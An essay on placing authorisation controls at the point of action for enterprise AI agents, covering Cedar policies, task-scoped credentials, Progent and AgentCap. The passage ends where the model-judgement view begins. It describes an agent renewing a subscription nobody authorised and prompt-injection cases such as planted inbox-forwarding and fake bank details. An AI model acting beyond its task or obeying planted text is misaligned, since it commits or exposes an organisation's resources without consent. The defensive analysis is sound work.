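# AI agents across enterprise systems: how to apply controls at the moment of action

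## What human users supplied and what an in-line control must do

An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal for a person or organisation. Companies use agents for jobs such as reconciling ledgers, sorting overnight alerts and processing invoices, and a single job can involve a database, a mail system and a payment service within a few minutes. Each system has its own controls, many of which assume that the user is a person at a screen. An agent with valid credentials passes the credential checks, and the literature on what else is needed to prevent costly mistakes is young and rather commercial.

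The model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its context and carries out its requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, describes the harness as the layer that links a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, and cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. In a single step, the harness gives the model a description of each available tool. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness passes the call to the relevant system. The harness then adds the reply to the model's context, where it may change what the model does next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), defines tool calls broadly enough to include reading a record as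 well as sending a payment, and treats the tool call as the moment when identity, permission and policy have to come together.

Many companies make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a shared format that lets an agent find and call tools. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) defines the host as the application the user sees, the server as the part that offers the tools, and the client as the part inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, though this gives little idea of how many of them companies use. MCP tools are "model-controlled", which means the model can discover and invoke them based on its own reading of the request. Under the specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse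 a call. In technical standards that word marks a recommendation, and the specification requires no particular form of user interaction, so a company can meet every requirement without giving anyone the ability to refuse a call.

A credential is the password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the caller's identity. Authentication checks that identity, and authorisation decides what the caller may do. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined authorising as granting a principal (the entity that holds rights and answers for their use) access to certain information. For agents, Surapani and colleagues treat authorisation more narrowly, as a decision on one requested action, under the company's policy and within what the user delegated. An agent can therefore hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request.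 OpenAI also distinguishes a "runtime credential" from "task authority".

In authorisation, a decision point determines whether to allow an action, and an enforcement point, which the action must pass through, carries out the decision. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's paper for the network company Cloudflare, assigns decisions to a service called the Access Engine and enforcement to the harness and the network. The software first freezes the complete request, including the resource and the recipient, then obtains a decision on it and executes that same request. Otherwise, the details of a payment could change after it was approved. This kind of control is in-line, meaning that it sits in the path of the action and can allow, change, hold or refuse it before it takes effect.

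### The pauses that came with human users

Saltzer and Schroeder used the now rare word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before reaching an object. Its purpose was to create an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access was necessary. Company workflows are full of such opportunities because their users have been people, and often nobody designed them as security controls.

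The most obvious thing human users supplied was a login. An employee signs in each morning from a known device, and companies attach single sign-on, device checks and risk scores to that login, as Silverlock notes. An agent with a valid token may start work at any hour, from a server, with no morning login to examine. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol also removed the opening handshake and the protocol-level session, so each request now stands alone. Servers still authenticate callers, but a control that checks only the start of a session has less to inspect.

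Screens also limited what people could do. A clerk's screen in a finance application might have a button for submitting an invoice but none for changing a supplier's bank details, and a company can come to rely on that missing button as if it were a permission rule. An agent calls the API behind the screen and can perform any operation its token permits. For this reason, OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service is different from approving each action it exposes, since searching tickets and administering the ticket system carry very different risks.

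Human users also supplied the labour of moving data. A person emailing customer records outside the company has to export them from the sales database, open them and attach them. Companies built their data-loss controls around the speed and quantities that people can manage. An agent with access to both the database and email can read the records in one call and send them in the next. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can approve sending a reply, but that approval does not undo the agent's earlier read of sensitive data or close other permitted routes by which the data could leave.

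Hand-offs between departments are a more deliberate control. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* recounts how David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in 1987 that security research had favoured military secrecy over the integrity of records, which mattered more to business. They proposed a policy of separation of duties, well-formed transactions (changes to data that only approved procedures can make) and an audit trail. Separation of duties assumes that two accounts belong to two people, each of whom might notice a problem. If one agent holds the tokens for both raising and approving an order, no second person looks at it. Running two copies of the same model under separate accounts restores the separation on paper, but a document that misleads one copy may well mislead the other.

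Periodic review relied on human users acting slowly. Silverlock describes least privilege for a human workforce (the rule that users get only the rights they need) as a policy that companies often review every quarter, which is tolerable when each user makes few decisions. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, whose author discloses that his company, Redpanda, builds infrastructure for governing agents, adds that typing speed and ignorance of other systems limit the damage one employee can do before somebody notices. Neither limit applies to an agent, whose actions may have finished days before a reviewer reads the log.

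Hesitation is the hardest of these to write into a policy. An approval rule works partly because an employee who notices an odd request asks a manager. Models also sometimes refuse or ask questions, so the essay at O'Reilly overgeneralises when it claims that an agent, unless explicitly told to, does not push back as a colleague might. A company can instruct an agent to escalate unusual cases, but the instruction works only when the model recognises a case as unusual. When it does not, an agent with a valid token can carry on.

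People are not especially good at any of this. They share passwords, approve each other's expenses without reading them and commit fraud. Neither OpenAI nor Silverlock gives figures for how often an employee's pause prevents harm, so we can't tell from their accounts how much protection a company loses when an agent takes over a job. The safer conclusion is that some controls depended partly on a person pausing, and that this pause is missing when an agent does the work.

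### The invoice and the renewal

OpenAI illustrates the difference with three ways of processing an approved invoice, all of which lead to the same payment when the invoice is routine. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and vendor record, then either submits it or takes it to someone else. Conventional software matches the invoice against fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

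Suppose the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and escalates. The conventional program stops because its rules don't cover renewing contracts. The agent may infer that renewal serves the task and try to pay. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, so each component that handles the payment can correctly allow it, and the company ends up with a contract that nobody with the authority to sign one agreed to.

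The example is constructed, and it makes the alternatives look slightly better than they are. A busy clerk might well renew the subscription without asking. A payment program whose rules cover only vendor and amount would also pay for a renewal if the charge looked like any other invoice. But the program would not notice the approaching expiry and act on it, as the agent does, and that initiative is the reason for using an agent.

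The good payment and the bad one have the same vendor, amount and credential. They differ in task scope, meaning the actions, resources and duration authorised for the specific task, so a control cannot tell them apart without the task scope as an input. OpenAI would limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for new commitments, so that routine invoices go through and the renewal waits for a person.

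### Software that already ran unattended

For decades, companies have run software that doesn't pause for a person. A payroll job moves large sums at night with nobody watching, often under a service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person) with broad permissions. If that was acceptable, an agent would seem to need no additional controls.

A payroll job follows a path that its developers fixed in advance. OpenAI describes conventional software as typically working this way, and Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about earlier software agents, which worked within predefined sets of actions. Developers could read, test and argue about the program before release, and their judgement then applied to every run. This also explains why over-broad service accounts did less harm than one might expect. A payroll program may have permission to delete the customer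 database, but it never uses that permission because none of its code deletes the database. If an agent is given the same account, any plan the model forms can use the permission, including a plan it forms after reading a misleading email.

Silverlock gives four reasons why controls for people and for service accounts both fit agents badly. One is that service accounts belong to long-lived programs and often carry long-lived keys with broad rights, whereas an agent's task may last minutes. The key stays valid after the task ends and remains in memory or logs, where a thief can find and reuse it. Another is that agents can act too fast for monitoring systems tuned to human activity. An agent with a database connection and open internet access can read a table and send it to an outside address before such a system has finished taking its sample. Silverlock therefore concludes that preventive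 controls have to run in-line, at the point of action.

His remaining reasons concern where rules are placed and what information reaches systems far from the original request. Teams commonly write rules into the prompt, such as an instruction never to touch production systems. The instruction influences the model's behaviour but does not enforce the rule, because the model can err and an attacker can plant contrary instructions in the material it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Authority also passes along chains of systems. An agent calls a tool, which calls a second agent, which calls a payment interface on behalf of the person who made the original request. The record of who asked, and for what, can be lost along the way, so the last system in the chain has to decide without it.

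Cloudflare sells the kind of network in which such controls would run, and Silverlock supports the argument about speed with a scenario and no measurements. But commercial interest does not explain all of the support for such controls. OpenAI, which sells agents, also recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Surapani and colleagues, who excluded vendor marketing from their review of 89 sources, also argue for deciding on each action instead of granting broad trust at the start.

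### Old principles for checking every access

The idea of checking every action is much older than agents. In the early 1970s, researchers studying military computers whose users held different security clearances described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of a user's permissions whenever that user's program tries to use data, a device or another program. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Commercial operating systems of the time were too large to meet the third requirement.

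All three requirements also apply to an in-line control for agents, though they can be hard to meet. To resist tampering, the control must give the agent no way to alter the rules or the component that applies them, which a rule in the prompt cannot do. The control must also run on every access, which is difficult when one task crosses several companies' systems. Finally, it must be small enough to test in full, which is easy for a short list of permitted operations but not for a language model that judges actions.

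Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement to check every access into a general design principle, complete mediation. They were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A token that an agent obtains in the morning and uses all day is such a stored result. Their principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident. Most companies grant rights by job role, so an agent that inherits them has "a role's worth of permissions for a single task's worth of work", according to the essay at O'Reilly.

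A system can check every request, as complete mediation requires, and still do the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers gave Tymshare's compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing file.

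Although no check was missing from this sequence, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so that a user who names an output file must also supply the authority to write there. An agent has the same problem, but it can be misdirected through any text it reads, whereas the compiler could be misdirected only through one file name. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with the user's authority.

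The story also weakens the reply about scheduled software. Tymshare's compiler was an ordinary program that followed a fixed path, but its excess permission still caused harm once a user's input reached it. Agents therefore differ from conventional software in degree, though the difference is large.

### Why an imprecise control may amount to none

Hardy saw another sign of trouble at Tymshare, where the rules for when a program could open a file kept growing more complex. Each clause that allowed access in a new situation introduced security holes in programs that had been secure, and each added restriction broke programs that had a legitimate need for access. The last time he wrote the rule down, it contained fourteen logical operators.

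Experience of this kind suggests a claim about agents that evidence can support or undermine. If a control cannot separate permitted from forbidden actions as they occur, either the company will probably remove it because it blocks too much useful work, or administrators will loosen it until it permits whatever the credential permits. The company would then eventually be left with no effective control, having spent more than if it had never installed one.

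An in-line control can err by refusing or holding a legitimate action (a false denial) or by allowing a forbidden one (a missed violation). Even a low rate of false denials can interrupt many long tasks. If a task takes 50 legitimate tool calls and the control wrongly stops 1 per cent of such calls, independently of one another, the chance that the task finishes without an interruption is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent, so roughly two tasks in five stall. A manager who sees that figure will want the rule relaxed, but the simplest way to relax it also lets through more violations.

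Silverlock observes that people who set policy may grant too much access to avoid support tickets, and that people who face constant approval requests stop reading them. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools. These are observations from practice, and neither source measures how often companies abandon or weaken a control.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A ban on writing to the financial ledger ignores context, yet it produces no false denials for an agent whose only job is to read reports, so nobody has a reason to lift it. Least privilege works in the same way, by removing rights that the task never needed. The claim is convincing where the control cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones, as with the invoice payment and the renewal when it can see only vendor and amount. How much of an agent's work involves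 such actions has to be measured, and it will differ between an agent that drafts replies and one that runs a purchasing department.

Three views compete over what to do about it:

- Companies should set fixed limits outside the model, as Silverlock proposes, with credentials that cover a single task and a harness and network that refuse everything else.
- A model should judge each action in its context, an approach that Silverlock attributes to Google's Beyond Zero, which puts a reasoning engine behind every authorisation decision.
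- Familiar identity and access controls can carry most of the load, as in OpenAI's guidance, with human approval for the few actions that are costly, regulated or hard to reverse.

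## The first view: fixed limits outside the model

The case for fixed limits starts from the fact that a model only writes requests, which other software has to carry out. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by two scientists at Amazon Web Services (AWS), concludes that a company should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put its controls where the model's output reaches the tools. Unlike the model, a program that compares a payment with a $5,000 limit never reads the email that prompted the request, so it applies the same limit whatever the email says.

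Besides checking every call with ordinary code, the proposal limits the agent's authority to what the task needs before work starts. Silverlock puts most of his emphasis on this second part. He would reduce what the agent can do so that there is less to judge, whereas much current work tries to improve each access decision. If an agent has no tool for writing to outside addresses, planted text cannot make it use one. Amazon's gateway goes a little further by identifying tools that the rules would always block and leaving them off the list the agent receives, so the model never sees them.

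AWS recommends a central gateway and rejects three alternatives. Fixing the whole workflow in code removes the flexibility that made an agent attractive, and asking a person to approve everything removes its autonomy. Writing checks into the code of the agent or its tools is more reliable than relying on the prompt or the model's training, but it scatters the security logic across many services, where it is hard to audit. Amazon sells the gateway it recommends, though the argument applies to any vendor's gateway.

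### One payment, from request to log

Suppose an accounts-payable agent decides to pay a supplier $1,200. The model writes a tool call that names the payment tool, vendor, amount and invoice. In Silverlock's design, the harness intercepts this call before it reaches the payment service. An adapter, a small piece of software written for that tool, then freezes the request. The frozen copy includes the operation, the resource, the recipient, the tenant (the organisation or unit whose data is involved) and every argument that affects how far the action reaches.

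The decision point checks the frozen copy against the authority granted for the task. If the copy is within that authority, the adapter executes that same copy without going back to the model for the details. If it isn't, the harness rejects the call and can return the reason to the model, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish.

The components that enforce the limits write the log entries. The log does not rely on the model's account of its own behaviour, because an attacker could influence that account through the same text that influences the model's actions. Each entry identifies the task and its template, the person the agent acted for, the component that enforced the decision, the operation, its scope, the result and the outcome. It also distinguishes reading data from changing it, because an agent that has read ten thousand records poses a different problem from one that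 has modified them.

Other designs also separate proposing an action from executing it. In *AGENTAO*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build this split into a harness for agents that run on a user's own machine, but they claim no formal safety guarantee. The split makes actions easier to inspect and refuse, but refusing the right ones depends on the rules.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation rules, and uses it in a product called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The product became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AgentCore's gateway turns each tool call into an authorisation request with four parts. The principal is the caller identified by the login token, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the arguments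 the model supplied.

A `permit` rule allows matching requests and a `forbid` rule refuses them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for combining them. If any `forbid` rule matches, the engine refuses the request. If none does and at least one `permit` rule matches, it allows the request. If nothing matches, it refuses. For a request $q$:

$$\text{allow}(q) \iff \text{some permit matches } q \ \text{ and no forbid matches } q$$

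With default deny, the company does not have to foresee every harmful action. When a developer connects a new tool, agents can't use it until a `permit` rule covers it (though a careless `permit` for all actions would cover it immediately). Because `forbid` overrides `permit`, a security team can ban something without reading every permission other departments have written. In an emergency, a single `forbid` rule with no conditions stops every tool behind the gateway, as AWS's *Common policy patterns* shows. The order of the rules makes no difference. An exception attached to a `forbid` rule narrows the ban, but the exempted actions still need a `permit` rule.

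Cedar deliberately has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier requests, so software can translate a set of rules into logical formulas and prove things about them. AWS uses such proofs to find rules that never match, always match, or cancel each other out. In one of its examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so no gold customer can get a refund. The same analysis compares old and new versions of a policy. It can show, for example, that adding a quantity condition to an exception for limited-edition products would allow an order for 73 units that the old version refused, even though the change appears to make the policy stricter.

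These proofs apply to the rules as written, so they can miss a rule that doesn't match its requirement. In an example from the documentation for Cedar in AgentCore, the requirement is that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below 500. It would therefore wrongly deny a refund of exactly $500. A check for logical errors would not catch this, because the rule is consistent and allows some requests but not all.

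The facts a rule uses also differ in their source. A customer's tier may come from the login token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model. A rule can keep the quantity within bounds, but it can't check whether the customer asked for that quantity.

### Cutting authority before the task starts

Silverlock calls the most that an agent may do in one task its capability ceiling. A person defines a task template once, for instance that reconciliation may read three named tables and post to one channel, and each run starts from that template. His description of how the ceiling is calculated amounts to

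$$C = (T \cap U \cap S) \cap R \cap N$$

where $T$ is the set of actions in the approved template, $U$ is what the person who started the task may do, and $S$ is what the agent service may do. The owners of the resources then remove whatever they do not allow, which leaves only actions in $R$, and the tenant's policy does the same with $N$. An action is within the ceiling only if it belongs to all five sets.

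If the template covers three tables and the person who starts the task may read two of them, the agent can read only those two. This also solves part of Hardy's confused deputy problem. A clerk's request cannot use a powerful service account's extra rights, because the clerk's own authority is one of the sets. Similarly, when a manager starts a narrow task, the agent does not get the manager's wider authority. The ceiling also has a time limit, perhaps ten minutes, which renewing the credential cannot extend. The agent can request less access than the ceiling allows, and Silverlock would lower the ceiling after a sensitive read, but only a newly authorised task can have more access.

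The number of templates grows with the number of different tasks, not the number of runs, which matters when a company starts thousands of short-lived agents a day. Each run still needs a credential that includes its permission ceiling. Two published extensions of OAuth, a widely used framework for giving software limited access to a service, provide most of what this requires.

The first, token exchange (RFC 8693), lets a broker exchange the service's broad token for a narrower one, limited to a particular receiving service, resource or scope. The new token can record the current actor in its `act` field. Nested `act` fields can preserve the earlier actors, so the last system in a chain can identify whom the agent is working for. The issuing server's policy determines how narrow the new token is.

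The second, proof of possession (RFC 9449), ties the token to a secret key that the harness holds and the model never receives. Every request must carry a proof made with that key, so a thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the key. The proof covers the request's HTTP method and address, but not its body, its query parameters or the tool's arguments. If a payment service accepts all payments at one address, the proof for a $1,200 payment to the supplier would also match a $12,000 payment to somebody else. The frozen copy of the request has to fill this gap. Neither standard defines a task template, so the company's own software must store and apply the ceiling.

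### A policy for the invoice agent

We can test rules of this kind on the invoice agent from OpenAI's example. The company wants the agent to pay an invoice only if the vendor is on a list, the amount is at most $5,000, and the invoice matches a purchase order.

The first two conditions are simple. The third is harder because, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the context of an ordinary Cedar rule is limited to the tool's input, which the model fills in. If the payment tool had a `poMatched` argument and the rule required it to be true, the rule would only check the agent's claim that it had found a match.

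A safer rule looks for the answer that the purchasing system gave. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes conditions that refer to events recorded earlier in the same session, written in a newer language called Dogwood that extends Cedar. AWS uses one to allow transfers only to an account that an earlier look-up returned. The invoice policy can follow the same pattern, with amounts in cents so that it needs only whole numbers:

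```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the company's gateway>"
)
when {
  ["V-1041", "V-2207"].contains(context.input.vendorId) &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 500000
}
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"Orders___match_invoice"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId,
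    output.vendorId: context.input.vendorId,
    output.amountCents: context.input.amountCents,
    output.matched: true
  }
};
```

The last block requires that, within the past hour, the purchasing system reported a match for the same invoice, vendor and amount. (The matching tool needs a `permit` rule of its own, or the agent can never obtain that report.) Three requests show how the policy behaves:

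| Request | Vendor listed | Within limit | Match on record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 to V-1041 for an approved invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| $1,200 to V-9310, named in an email about "new bank details" | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| $2,400 to V-2207 to renew the document-signing subscription | Yes | Yes | Depends on the purchasing system | See below |

The renewal is outside the task, but it passes both the vendor rule and the amount rule, so only the last block can stop the gateway from paying it. Whether it does depends on how the purchasing system defines a match. If the system requires an open order for this particular charge, it finds none and the gateway refuses the payment. If it compares only vendor and amount, and last year's standing order with the vendor is still open, it reports a match and the gateway pays for the renewal, even though every component worked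 as specified.

The company could close this gap by turning "tonight's approved invoices" into a list that a program can check each payment against. Silverlock describes a similar limit in a different setting, where a reconciliation agent cannot write messages to the finance channel. It can only hand over an identifier for a stored result, and a trusted adapter posts that result in a fixed format of statuses and totals, with no free text. A payment tool could likewise accept only an invoice number and look up the vendor and amount itself. It would refuse any invoice outside the batch that a person approved for the run. The renewal is not in that batch, so the agent could not pay it.

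Checking history has drawbacks. Rules with temporal conditions can't use Cedar's formal analysis, and decisions can take longer as the event log grows, as InfoQ (2026) reports from AWS's account. If the agent sends the matching request and the payment at the same moment, the payment may arrive before the match is recorded and be wrongly denied. The rules can look back at most 24 hours, so a match made on Friday can't support a payment on Monday.

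### Progent: rules written for each task

A finance department can write a template for invoices, but it is harder to write rules in advance for an assistant that receives a different request every few minutes. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules for each task and ordinary code enforce them.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only one call, a search for that email. The agent finds that the task is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the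 call and returns an error, and the agent then posts the summary.

Each rule specifies a tool, whether to allow or forbid it, and conditions on its arguments. The rule's fallback for blocked calls can end the run, consult the user or return an error. As in Cedar, `forbid` rules take precedence, and the software blocks any call that no rule matches.

The weak point is obvious: the model that revises the policy reads the results of tool calls, including whatever an attacker has planted in them. Progent therefore asks a model whether the policy needs an update before showing it the result. If the answer is yes, a model drafts a new policy $P'$ with the result in view. An SMT solver, a program that settles whether a logical formula can be true, then compares the draft with the current policy $P$. With $A(P)$ for the set of calls that $P$ allows, it checks whether

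$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the new policy is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, regardless of what the planted text contains.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while some of the data contains hostile instructions. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten other scenarios, Progent cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled legitimate ones. Three attacks designed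 to target Progent, one of which told the model to allow every tool, raised the success rate only slightly.

In that test the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's flags blocked nothing and did not produce the 1.0 per cent. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy unchanged throughout the task, attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Most of the protection therefore came from writing the rules before the agent read anything untrusted, which supports Silverlock's preference for setting limits at the start.

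Human approval reduced successful attacks to zero, but the experiment assumed the reviewer would reject malicious addresses and unrestricted payment tools. Only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval. Because this is a share of updates, not tasks, a company can't tell from it how often the agent would interrupt someone.

Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Their reason is fair, since such attacks use only privileges that the task needs, and they do not claim that Progent stops them. The subscription renewal is a similar case.

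### AgentCap: a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes back to Hardy's remedy, the capability. The agent has no standing right to use a tool. For each call, it must obtain a signed token that names the action, the resource, the session and the declared purpose. In the paper's sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds, works once, and is available only to an agent that has already obtained a balance-lookup token.

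A policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- The agent is not in a sandbox following earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The tool appears in the company's catalogue.
- Protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
- The declared purpose is on the tool's list.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds tokens for any prerequisite steps in the same session.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders.

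A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. If an agent passes its authority to another agent, the second token's budget and lifetime cannot exceed those of the first.

AgentCap differs from a plain list of permissions mainly because it checks where information came from. Policy authors mark certain arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a payment. They also label the user's request and selected application fields as trusted, and free text from documents or tool results as untrusted. If a recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, the engine blocks the payment. If the user supplied the number, the payment can go ahead even when the number also appears in an email. Surapani and colleagues would similarly consult two records at each decision, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where the content behind the request came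 from. The declared purpose is weaker evidence because the model supplies it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from a second benchmark, InjecAgent, with two OpenAI models:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
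| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

With no attacker present, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4, or about three and seven of the 97 tasks. On InjecAgent's smaller set of clean cases, the rate fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. These are single runs, so a difference of a few tasks may be noise.

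The zeros are impressive. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the users' tasks, then froze it before the tests. To their credit, they included no rules aimed at particular attacks. But they knew the tasks in advance, and few companies will have that advantage, because someone writing rules for a working department usually doesn't have a complete list of what people will ask for next month.

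The same paper casts doubt on the claim that Progent preserves useful work. In its AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, agents completed 68.04 per cent of clean tasks under Progent and 78.35 per cent under AgentCap. Progent's rate was about 13 points below an unprotected agent's, a loss that Shi and colleagues did not find. The paper's explanation is that Progent's generated rules often restrict arguments to values the model predicted, and so block legitimate calls that use other values. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison needs to be repeated independently, because the developers of a rival system ran it on a setup that restored the two hotel attacks.

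A smaller set of controlled scenarios tested each part separately. A baseline that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before it ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and finished the legitimate work. AgentCap also rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

The agent's trust score could make false denials worse, because every denial lowers it. The score starts at 0.8, and the sample policy requires 0.8 for a payment. By the paper's formulas, one denial cuts the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. A single false denial could therefore stop an invoice agent from paying anything for the rest of a shift.

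### Who writes the rules

Fixed limits move judgement to an earlier moment and to a different person, who has to know which arguments are dangerous, which sources deserve trust and which steps must come first. AgentCap enforces a policy even if the policy is wrong. Its remaining failures with GPT-4o fell into three groups. Two were gaps in the rules: arguments that nobody had marked as protected, and fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The third was attacks that sought a text reply and didn't need a tool. The customer-service policy in the same study included a permission to delete customers, but no agent could obtain it because two other rules contradicted each other. The invoice policy above also has a gap, since it doesn't stop the agent from paying the same matched invoice twice within the hour.

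Defenders reply that rules, unlike a model's judgement, can be examined before anything happens. AgentCap's program for analysing policies before deployment found the contradiction over deleting customers. AWS lets administrators describe a rule in plain language, has a model translate it into Cedar, and then checks the result against the actual list of tools and with formal analysis. AWS reports that this process significantly improves accuracy but gives no figure. A company can also run its rules in AWS's `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records the actions they would block without blocking them. The policy owner can then count false denials before they affect any user.

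These replies work well against rules that are malformed, contradictory or too strict, but they don't catch a clear, consistent rule that allows too much unless someone who knows the business well enough to object reads it.

### When the task changes

The to-do list in Progent's example is a legitimate reason for an agent to need more authority halfway through a task. The planted instruction to forward the inbox also reached the agent inside a tool result. Any method of expanding authority during a task has to distinguish between the two.

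Silverlock avoids the problem by never expanding a task's authority. Work beyond the ceiling must start as a new task with its own authorisation, and even a person cannot widen the current task's limits. Progent allows expansion with approval, which loses less work but relies on an approver who may be tired or hurried. AgentCap records the reason for a denial and returns it to the agent, which can then try an authorised alternative. A good argument for Silverlock's strict rule is that by the time an agent asks for more authority, it has already read any content an attacker planted.

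Such strict limits suit some jobs better than others. A nightly reconciliation rarely needs a tool that it didn't need the night before, but a support agent may meet a new kind of problem with every customer. Limits set in advance will either stop the support agent often or be very broad. Silverlock recommends starting with one bounded agent, such as a reconciliation job, a log sorter or a bot that proposes code changes. His model is strongest for these agents, and his advice gives little indication of how well it would work for customer support.

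### Purposes that rules cannot express

Some instructions refer to facts that don't appear in any field. "Offer a refund if we treated the customer badly" is a reasonable rule for a human employee, but a system can't apply it by comparing amounts and account numbers. An email can also go to the right customer through the right tool and still contain something the company should never have put in writing. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output from the scope of their system.

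In June 2026, Amazon moved part of the way towards such cases by letting policies use the results of its content filters (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A rule can now depend on a score for harmful content or for a suspected prompt attack, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. Ordinary code still makes the final comparison, but the filter calculates the score from the text, so a cleverly worded message may be able to change it. A company that relies on these conditions can judge content to some extent, but it loses some of the certainty that led it to choose fixed rules.

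The stricter reply is to redesign the tool so that an action's purpose no longer needs judging, as with the payment tool that accepts only invoices from an approved batch. This works for payments and for any report that can fit a fixed form. But it takes engineering effort for every tool, and it can't help where the output has to be free text, such as an answer to a customer's complaint.

### Reviewing grants from logged use

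Templates also go out of date. Silverlock addresses this with a Grant Review Loop, which compares each template with the log of what agents did under it. If many successful runs never used a permission, the loop proposes removing it. If failed runs repeatedly include the same refusal, the loop may propose adding a permission, but only if the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request. A human policy owner decides whether to accept each proposal, and changes apply only to future tasks.

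He acknowledges that such evidence can mislead. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used for months may still be needed for a rare recovery procedure. The loop therefore recommends changes but does not make them.

Silverlock reports no trial of the loop, so we don't know how much it would improve templates. The policy owner who reviews its proposals may also be the person he worries about elsewhere, who grants too many permissions to avoid support tickets. The loop's two questions are about unused permissions and failed requests. If the invoice agent renews the subscription and nobody complains, the log shows a successful run that used the permission to pay that vendor, which looks like a reason to keep the permission.

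## The second view: a model that judges each action in context

The subscription renewal can pass a rule about vendors and amounts because neither field shows that the payment is outside the agent's job. A colleague who knew the job was to pay tonight's approved invoices would probably notice. Supporters of the second view want a model to make this kind of judgement about every action, considering the person, the data and the task.

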